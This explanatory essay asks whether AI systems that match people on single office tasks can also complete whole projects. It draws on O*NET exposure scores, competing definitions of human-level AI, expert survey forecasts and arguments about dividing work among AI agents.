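# Whether AI that matches people on single tasks can match them at whole office projects

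## Tasks, projects and jobs

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text and computer code. They now do many single pieces of office work, such as summarising a contract or building a spreadsheet, about as well as professionals do. They less often finish whole projects, which consist of many such pieces, on their own. Researchers disagree about what this gap means. Some expect skill at the pieces to lead to skill at whole projects, while others think a project requires things that none of its pieces requires. Researchers disagree partly because they use "task", "project" and "job" for very different amounts of work.

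The sales director of a medium-sized company might ask an analyst in the department for a report on the last quarter. The analyst would ask a colleague in finance for the figures, clean them, analyse them, write up the results, revise the draft after the director's comments and present the report at a meeting.

The smallest unit in this work is a *step*, such as fetching the file, deleting a duplicate row, or computing one column. Steps add up to a *task*, a self-contained piece of work with a stated goal and a result that someone can judge. "Turn this file into a table with one row per sale, all in dollars" is a task, and a second analyst could check the table without knowing what it is for. The whole report is a *project*, a set of dependent tasks that together produce one requested result, often over days or months. O'Reilly's *Defining a Project*, a text on project management, likewise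 defines a project as activities that share one goal and that people must complete in a specified sequence. The analyst's *job* includes this project along with next quarter's report, the department's dashboards, stray questions from salespeople, and knowing who in finance answers e-mail.

A *chain* is a sequence of steps or tasks in which later ones use the results of earlier ones. If the analyst counts refunds as sales while cleaning the data, the mistake passes into the analysis, the text and the slides, even if the analyst does those well.

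Some economists divide work up differently. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how firms split work between people and AI. They use "step" for what most economists call a task, and "task" for a block of steps that a firm gives to one worker.

A chatbot that writes a paragraph on request can do some of the analyst's tasks, but it cannot take actions as an *agent* can. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents at a workshop as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). For example, a model might query the sales database, read the error message that comes back, correct the query and try again. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the steps in advance. A script that pulls the figures every quarter, has a model summarise them and mails out the summary is a workflow. A model that finds a region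 missing and decides to write to finance about it is working as an agent.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model, including the connection to the database, the e-mail account, a place to keep notes between sessions, automatic checks, and perhaps helper agents for parts of the work. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so most findings about what AI can do are about a model and a scaffold together.

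*End-to-end completion* means finishing a project from request to accepted result with no human help in between. What counts as help is a little unclear. A human analyst also needs the colleague's figures and the director's comments, so an agent that asks for them isn't getting help in this sense. But if the director recomputes the totals and sends back the right ones, that should count as help, because the director has done part of the analyst's work.

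### Work as a list

Most research on AI and employment starts from lists of tasks. In the standard economic model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a new technology takes over or speeds up only some of them. Economists built this model long before language models, to explain how computers and industrial machines affected wages and employment. To apply it, researchers need a list of what workers do, such as the one in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations.

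O\*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 task descriptions, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and rates tasks on how important they are, how relevant they are to the occupation and how often workers do them. Tasks that score high enough on both relevance and importance count as "core", and the rest as "supplemental".

Our analyst would probably count as a business intelligence analyst. O\*NET's *Business Intelligence Analysts* page lists 17 tasks, ranked by importance. The top task, with a score of 91, is generating reports that summarise business data for executives and other readers, and this one task covers the entire quarterly project. Collecting data ranks eighth, well below technical support for existing dashboards, although the reports depend on that data. Cleaning the figures and revising a draft after comments are not listed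 separately.

Such a list appeals to researchers because they can grade each line separately, add up the grades, and join the result to official statistics on wages and employment. This usually produces an *exposure score*. The most widely cited one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, at equal quality. Human annotators and GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, both graded the tasks. They marked a task as directly exposed if a chat model alone would save that much time, as exposed with software if someone would first have to build a tool on top of the model, and otherwise as unexposed.

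Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by taking a weighted average of its tasks' exposure, with core tasks counting double. Their main measure gives a task full credit if a chat model alone would halve the time it takes, and half credit if that would require extra software. Suppose an occupation has four core tasks, each weighing 0.2, and two supplemental tasks, each weighing 0.1. If two of the core tasks get full credit and a third gets half, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. By this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

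These numbers measure time saved for a person who is still doing the job. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks where a model helps the worker from tasks where it replaces the worker. An occupation may therefore count as exposed even if no AI system could finish any of its tasks alone.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced how governments, AI companies and academics used the 2023 scores in later work, and found that the original caveats were often left out. They also cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same grading scheme with three newer models and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. Newer indices have changed the information used for grading more than the unit being graded. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026)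 gives the grading model retrieved news passages and survey answers from workers, but each query still concerns one task in one occupation.

### What the list leaves out

An exposure score is an average across tasks, so it does not depend on their order or on how they connect.

O\*NET's most obvious omission is the order in which tasks are done. Demirer and colleagues needed that order for their model, so they used descriptions of business processes in which practitioners had listed the steps in working order. For O\*NET's own occupations, they had a language model arrange the tasks in a plausible sequence.

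Dependence between tasks is harder to reconstruct, because a later task can send a worker back to an earlier one. The write-up of the sales report needs the analysis, and the analysis needs the clean table. Then the director asks why returns look so high in the north, and the analyst has to go back to the raw file, find the double-counted refunds and redo much of the work that followed. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks are precursors of others, and that a list may miss skills that competent workers use without naming them. They wrote that if a list of tasks misdescribes how most work in an occupation happens, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

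This seems too harsh on their own study. A list of tasks is a reasonable basis for estimating how much time a model might save on separate pieces of work, but a much poorer one for judging whether an agent could deliver the report. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out a further limitation of all exposure measures when they are used to look ahead. They are based on the tasks in an existing work process, which AI is likely to alter.

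Hand-offs are the points where work or information passes from one person to another. The colleague in finance may know that the northern office books its refunds a month late, but nothing in the file shows it, so the analyst will learn it only by asking or from having made the mistake last year. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) call this organizational difficulty in *Harder Than the Task*. They distinguish it from technical difficulty, which is the difficulty of doing the work once the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are all given. Organizational difficulty arises when someone must first find those things, reconcile them or obtain them from other people. In their example, a personnel officer has to determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits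 administrator and some former employees, and these sources may conflict.

O\*NET does cover working with others to a limited extent. For business intelligence analysts, it rates communication with supervisors, peers and subordinates at 81 for importance, and coordinating other people's work at 43. But it lists these as further separate entries, and doesn't show which figures the analyst needs from whom or what happens to the report if those figures come late.

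Most tests of AI systems have the same gap. Barres and colleagues labelled 522 prominent benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for scoring models, and found that the makers of only 118 (23%) claimed to include even one of six organizational conditions, such as information spread among several people or a decision that belongs to someone else. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, so they have some interest in finding existing ones incomplete. But the count relies on the makers' own claims, which if anything should overstate what the benchmarks include.

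### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether competence at tasks brings competence at projects may be asking about logic, about today's systems or about the near future.

Being able to do every task in a project does not logically imply being able to do the project, on any ordinary meaning of "task". Suppose a system can do each of the six tasks in the sales report when someone gives it a clear instruction and sound inputs. In the actual project, nobody provides these, so the system has to analyse the table it cleaned itself, including any mistakes, and notice without prompting that a region is missing. Adding enough tasks to the list, such as "notice missing data", "decide when to ask finance again" and "keep the slides consistent with the text", would make the inference valid, but the list would then contain the whole project and the conclusion would be trivial. It also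 matters a good deal whether "can do" means usually or every time. Definitions of human-level AI differ on these points.

Logic alone can't settle whether today's AI systems can match people at whole projects, so the question needs evidence. Most people who can clean data, analyse it and write clearly can also produce a sales report, though nothing in logic guarantees it. The same might be true of AI agents, or only of some models, scaffolds and kinds of project. Researchers can find out by giving agents whole projects and examining the results, or by watching what happens when companies use them. This evidence is newer than the work on task lists. As late as November 2026, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) described direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks inside real projects as limited.

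Whether agents will soon manage whole projects is a forecast, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. An agent that fails at the sales report this year may succeed next year, and steady improvement may stall. Arguments often mix these questions. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay mostly about software engineering, first describes how what a programmer learns on one piece of a project affects the rest. It then extends a trend line to estimate that software engineering would be fully automated in the late 2030s, or the early 2030s if a faster recent pace held. Quicker progress would make those dates wrong without affecting the description of projects.

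The answers matter for forecasts of automation, because a forecaster who counts the tasks exposed to AI can expect very different effects on employment from one who looks for finished projects, even when both consider the same systems. They also matter for claims that human-level AI is already here, which became common after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported that the company had suggested artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said outright that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a definition or a test.

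Four views on how tasks relate to projects recur in the literature:

- Competence carries over, because long work breaks down into short pieces; *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that human work seems to become easier to divide the longer it gets.
- Errors multiply, so that a small chance of failure at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long chain.
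- A project contains more than its tasks, since someone has to hold the whole in mind and change course as the work turns up new facts, which is the position of Second Thoughts.
- Firms will rearrange the work, giving AI the stretches it does well and placing people where a check is worth its cost, as in the model of Demirer and colleagues, so that AI could transform an office without matching any one worker in it.

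## What definitions of human-level AI require

Researchers usually define human-level AI as AI that can do certain things at least as well as people. Some definitions specify mental abilities, others tasks, and others whole occupations. This choice largely determines whether a system must be able to finish projects to count as human-level.

### Definitions by task

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as with jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. "Unaided" presumably excludes a system whose mistakes a person has to correct. But the definition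 doesn't limit how small or large a task can be.

A 2019 survey used a fixed list of tasks. Its definition, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints, required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The machines only had to do this "collectively", so one system could clean the sales analyst's data and another could analyse it, without either having to work from the other's results.

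Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, propose a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the "Expert" and "Exceptional" levels raise the bar to the 90th and 99th percentiles. The comparison group includes only people who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues also want the tasks to include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. The analyst needs the latter if a region is missing from the file.

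Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a system should be tested on or what share of them it has to pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also rated autonomy separately from capability, and thought a fully autonomous agent would probably require at least an Exceptional AGI. Under their scheme, a system could therefore match the median professional at most tasks and still need a person to run the project.

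Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes the length of the work part of the definition. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. Ngo extends the definition to groups by adding the number of people working. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working for a year.

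At the time, Ngo judged existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. He sorts systems this way partly because staying coherent over time is very hard, even for people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also measures ability in human working time, but its time horizons fix a success rate, whereas Ngo requires the system to beat experts.

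### Definitions by job or economic value

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his condition that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Progress could then be measured as the fraction of those jobs that a program can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than one in which a robot has to earn a university degree. Nilsson wrote of "tasks or 'jobs'" as if the two words meant the same thing.

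Grace and colleagues asked about *full automation of labour* (FAOL) separately from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. For both FAOL and HLMI, respondents had to judge feasibility and ignore adoption.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Work" could mean tasks, projects or jobs, and the definition gives no way to measure "most" of it. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what a system can do, but point out that a system may create economic value only once people deploy it, and that legal or social obstacles can delay deployment. OpenAI has since given AGI a smaller place in its stated principles, according to heise online's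 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Other definitions in this family require AI to be able to do a particular share of jobs. An expert survey from 2012–13 asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces its questionnaire. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets the share at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It treats the time AI would then take to spread through the economy as a separate forecast.

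The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel, gives the most detailed definition. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

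At least one proposed definition requires an AI to complete a whole project. Under Mustafa Suleyman's definition, which Morris and colleagues review, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. A system would be unlikely to pass without managing a long chain of decisions, but passing would show little about whether it could write a quarterly report.

### Definitions by ability

A person with a good memory, sound reasoning and wide knowledge can usually learn an office job, so it makes sense to define human-level AI by abilities like these. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts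 for up to 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these totals are out of date. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information. Hendrycks and colleagues test this by, for example, asking a model to recall yesterday's discussion or to format a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week.

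Of the ten abilities, this one probably matters most for projects. Users can partly make up for its absence by putting a project's whole history into the model's context window, the text it can consider at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this does not scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers disagree about how much projects depend on continual learning, which means lasting improvement at a job from doing it.

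Planning is worth one point out of 100. In the sample question, the system has to write a 14-day itinerary through three European cities, given the available flights and a date for meeting a friend. It does not have to book the flights, discover that one is cancelled and rearrange the rest.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on processing speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points towards AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that even a system with a total of 90% could have a crippling form of amnesia. This is a fair criticism of the partial scores, but it doesn't apply to the definition, because a system without memory storage can never reach 100%.

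The larger limitation, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, is that they define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, *Replacement AI*, for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that the ability-based definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. Google researchers take a similar ability-based approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which starts from a taxonomy of human cognition.

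The following table compares the main definitions. Its last column shows whether each one covers long chains of work.

| Definition | Unit judged | Every or most | Performance required | Cost clause | Chains included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Task | Every | Better than human workers | Cheaper than workers | Depends on what counts as a task |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Occupation | Every | Better than human workers | Cheaper than workers | Yes |
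| 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* | O\*NET task | Over 90% | Better than the median paid worker | None | Only where a listed task is itself a project |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Cognitive task | Most | Median skilled adult | None | Left open |
| *t*-AGI, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* | Cognitive task, with time *t* | Most | Better than most experts | None | Yes, up to length *t* |
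| Employment test, Nilsson | Job | Ordinary human jobs, with partial credit | Able to perform the job | None | Yes |
| Charter, OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Most | Better than humans | None | Left open, though "highly autonomous" suggests it |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Task within an occupation | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human cost | Not necessarily |
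| 90% of jobs, Astral Codex Ten | Knowledge-work job | 90% | Able to do the job | None | Yes, within those jobs |
| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Mental ability | Every | Well-educated adult | None | No |

None of these definitions specifies how often the machine must succeed at the work. Most compare it with people, so it may fail as often as they do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition Morris and colleagues also review, does mention reliability, but asks only that it be comparable to a human's.

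Whether an AI system matches a person can depend on whether one compares single tasks or whole projects. An analyst may make more mistakes than the AI system on each separate task, yet notice them while writing up the results and deliver the better report.

### Why researchers expect tasks decades before occupations

If an occupation is a large and complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL cannot come later than HLMI. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former employee of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, Katja Grace originally meant "task" in this broad sense. The survey's definition of FAOL supports this reading, since it calls an occupation "the task" that machines carry out.

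The researchers who answered put FAOL much later than HLMI in all four waves of the survey. The table gives the years by which their combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each.

| Survey taken | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first wave of the survey, which had 352 respondents. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They asked 1,714 about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, assigning the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast reaches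 a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, and this ten-year gap widens at higher probabilities.

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's dates as 2042 and 2098 and adds that the survey's authors do not yet know what causes the gap. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. For the 2023 wave, most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, according to the journal version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

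The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in the raw survey answers, so curve fitting did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave median answers of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Others were asked for the probability by a fixed date, and their median answers were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50.

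#### Framing

Small changes of wording affect these forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Many researchers evidently have no settled forecast to report. But this 17-year difference is much smaller than the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL).

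The two sets of questions also had respondents consider different examples before the final forecast. Before forecasting HLMI, respondents predicted dates for four tasks from a list of 39. Before forecasting FAOL, they predicted when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. The combined forecasts put surgeons and AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks. Respondents who were unsure what "all occupations" covered may have taken these examples as typical and based their answers on them. The former AI Impacts employee suggests checking whether people who happened to draw easy tasks also gave earlier dates for HLMI, as they should have if examples have this effect.

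Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a catastrophe could in principle have given later dates for FAOL. This explanation seems weak, because it requires most of them to have noticed that their question lacked an assumption they had never been shown.

#### Adoption and physical work

Some respondents may have forecast when machines would take over all occupations, although the survey told them not to. "Full automation of labour" (FAOL) sounds like a description of the economy, and even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as requiring economic deployment. However, this would mean that respondents expected people to keep jobs for more than half a century after machines could do them better and more cheaply. Astral Codex Ten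 gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. That is one writer's guess about office work alone, but more than half a century is a long delay by comparison.

Another possibility is that respondents thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, in which case the gap would measure how long they expected robotics to lag behind. The late date for surgeons fits this idea, but the occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated mostly do not. Computing and mathematics accounted for 91 answers and the sciences for 77, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. AI researchers may, however, overrate the difficulty of work like their own.

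#### A narrow reading of "task"

The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that respondents thought of tasks as narrow and well specified. Occupations also include responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks in that sense, so machines might be able to do every task long before they could do every job.

The combined 2023 forecast put "every task" slightly earlier than one of the 39 tasks on the list, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. This suggests that many respondents were not thinking of literally every task. Few of them answered both questions, however, so the result doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. The list also included a few real projects, such as building a payment site from scratch and researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. Respondents asked about one of those had a reason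 to read "task" broadly.

A narrow reading of "task" can explain the gap only if respondents also believe that occupations are much harder for machines than the tasks within them. That belief cannot explain the gap without the narrow reading, because under the broad reading every occupation is already a task. If both explanations are right, many AI researchers in 2023 and 2024 expected that it would take decades to get from machines that can do any short, well-defined task to machines that can do any job.

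This is probably the best explanation of the gap, with framing responsible for part of it. The gap is still weak evidence about AI. The combined FAOL date moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years considered at most the next 50 years, so forecasts for the next century are largely extrapolation. Adamczewski also found that opinion on FAOL was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of fitted forecasts lay near 0% and another near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts showed no such split. Respondents may have understood the question in different ways, or some may have thought that certain jobs would never be automated.

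Adamczewski found that writers cite the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. He proposes combining the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. That reasonably summarizes the answers, but it averages over the ambiguity that produced the gap between the two dates, and it is of little use for estimating when AI could do an analyst's job.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer question is more specific because it places tasks within occupations. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050. AGI may exist before the experts agree that it does.

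### What "every task" ranges over

Whether HLMI includes competence at projects depends on what counts as a task, because HLMI requires that machines can do every task. If the quarterly sales report itself counts as a task, machines that meet the definition can produce it. If only its component tasks count, that conclusion needs a further premise, that a machine able to do each of them separately can also produce the whole report. The dispute over whether competence carries over from tasks to projects is about this premise.

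On the broad reading, project competence follows by definition, so anyone who claims to have built HLMI has to demonstrate it. Passing a thousand short tests would not be enough, and HLMI would not have arrived if workers still did even one kind of project better or more cheaply. Month-long projects count, and so does coordinating other people's work. A commenter on the post about the survey argues that "all tasks" must also include managerial, political and strategic decisions. On that view, HLMI comes close to machines running the world, which is probably more than most respondents had in mind.

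HLMI is much easier to test on the narrow reading, because researchers can list short tasks and grade them one at a time. But the results don't show whether the machines can complete a whole office project, such as a report.

FAOL and Nilsson's employment test do not have this ambiguity. Nobody could hold the analyst's job without delivering the quarterly report, or something that serves the director equally well. A system that can do the job must therefore be able to complete such projects, including the parts that are not on any task list.

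Even if projects count as tasks, a system could meet a definition that requires only "most" or "90%" of tasks and still fail at projects. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for business intelligence analysts, one of which covers the whole sales report. A system that could do only the other 16 could do 94% of the list. For this occupation, it would meet the 90% threshold in the 2019 survey's definition. It would also meet the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if that refers to the number of tasks, but might well not if it refers to working time. The institute's wording is ambiguous on this point.

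OpenAI's charter raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A system that outperformed people at 60% of all work by value would satisfy the charter's "most" even if all of that work came in short, separate pieces and the system never finished a long project. Such a system hardly seems "highly autonomous", as the charter also requires, but its definition doesn't specify how long a system must work unattended to qualify.

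A score of 100% on the AGI measure of Hendrycks and colleagues would show that a system has the abilities with which educated people usually learn to do projects, but not that it can do projects. People with these abilities also tend to have others that the test leaves out, such as persistence and a sense of when a result looks wrong. The uneven scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a reason to doubt that this is true of machines.

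These differences affect what people mean when they say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said that it does. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but did not specify how long the tasks were. Two respondents could therefore agree on everything current systems can do and still answer differently, if one was thinking of tasks that take an hour and the other of tasks that take three months.

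Under Ngo's definition, a claim about AGI would have to state a task length. A one-hour AGI beats most analysts at most of what they can do in an hour, and a three-month AGI beats them at most of what they can do in three months. The definition leaves open whether the first kind of system will soon lead to the second.

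## The case that competence at tasks carries over to whole projects

People who hold this view usually accept that today's AI systems finish whole projects less often than single tasks. They expect the gap to close without any special breakthrough, because they see a project as just more of the kinds of work AI already does well. Their arguments concern management, the division of labour, the skills that long work requires, and how independently people really work.

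### Managing a project is also made of tasks

Besides doing the analysis, an analyst who produces a sales report plans the work, asks the director what should count as a return, hands some of the work to a colleague and checks what comes back. Each of these is a task, because it has a goal and a result that someone can judge. Holding a project together consists of tasks like these, so an AI that is good at all tasks can do that as well as the separate pieces.

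The argument is trivial unless it assumes that planning, checking and asking questions are general skills, so that an AI that can check one spreadsheet against its source can check most others. People's skills do carry over to some extent, which is why firms hire project managers from other firms. But a new manager also needs local knowledge, such as when the northern office books its refunds.

Most evidence that AI is good at tasks comes from tests that don't test management. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of METR's time-horizon measurements, objects that METR's tasks were all precisely specified and automatically checkable. A model can do well on such tasks without having to ask what someone wants. The argument depends on AI being good at every task, but these tests can only show that it is good at the tasks researchers have found easy to grade.

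Doing a management task on request is also different from noticing that it needs doing. A test can present a vague request and ask the model to write clarifying questions, but in a real project nobody points out that the request is vague. If models write good questions when told to but otherwise start work without asking any, the project fails even though they have the skill.

### Dividing the work

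Firms regularly finish projects that no single employee could. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies a similar idea to advanced AI under the name "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded piece of work, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler expected developers to keep adding services, including some that help develop new ones, until together they could do practically anything people can do. No single system would need to be broadly competent or pursue a goal for months.

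Drexler wrote largely about safety, and wanted to show that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own aims. People could still choose the goals and approve the plans. His model therefore supports the claim that bounded skills can add up to very broad ones, but gives less support to the claim that they would do so without human help in between.

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra applies the idea to projects of different lengths. A one-hour job, such as debugging a failing test, is hard to split among several people because each step depends on all the earlier ones. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and teams nearly always divide projects that take several person-years. Cotra compares many of these large projects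 to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each.

On an extreme version of this view, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and careful records would mean no one had to remember the whole project. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog tentatively guesses that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

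Cotra thinks dividing a project into smaller tasks for AI agents probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task-tracking software doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that sense to carry it out might itself take two months, far too long for an agent limited to 80 hours.

The agents could try to divide the planning as well. Suppose that planning always takes a third as long as the work it covers, as in Cotra's example, and that a working month has 167 hours. The project then takes about 1,000 hours and its plan about 333. Planning how to write that plan takes 111 hours, and planning that step takes 37, which is short enough for the agents to handle. The total is about 1,480 hours, roughly 50% more than the project alone. Since agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, as Cotra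 points out, a firm might be willing to pay for the extra hours.

However, the calculation assumes that planning can be divided as cleanly as the rest of the work, which is doubtful. Deciding where to divide a project is the task that most requires understanding the whole project. The right divisions can also change. When the director asks about returns in the north, the answer depends on how the data was cleaned, but in a divided project the agent that cleaned it finished its part last week.

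Software is probably a favourable case, because programmers can define in code how two parts connect and test each part separately. Cotra's own prediction is that the method might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects. Office projects seldom have such clear boundaries. Even for AI research, the writer Ramez Naam argues that teams of agents are less effective than many people believe, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

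### The same skills at every length

Someone who has run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project. Both require noticing mistakes, splitting up work and replanning when circumstances change, and the longer project requires few new skills. Going from hour-long to day-long projects seems harder, because the worker has to start keeping notes and recovering from errors. If so, an AI that has learned these skills should progress quickly from medium-length projects to very long ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, allows for this in its models. In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman quotes a draft forecast that also relies on this reasoning, which he disputes.

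Forecasters express this idea using METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI is predicted to finish with a given probability. If an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, then after 28 months it will have doubled seven times, to about 2,000 hours, or one working year. It would keep growing after that but always remain finite.

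Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI reaches a working year after about 21 months, which is only a little sooner. But the doubling times now add up to 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. After that, the AI would have doubled infinitely many times, and the length of a task would no longer limit it. Forecasters call this superexponential growth.

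Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks there is a good argument that growth in AI time horizons must eventually become superexponential, since a true AGI would have an infinite time horizon. But researchers have little data on how strong this effect is. Kwa notes that changing its strength in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

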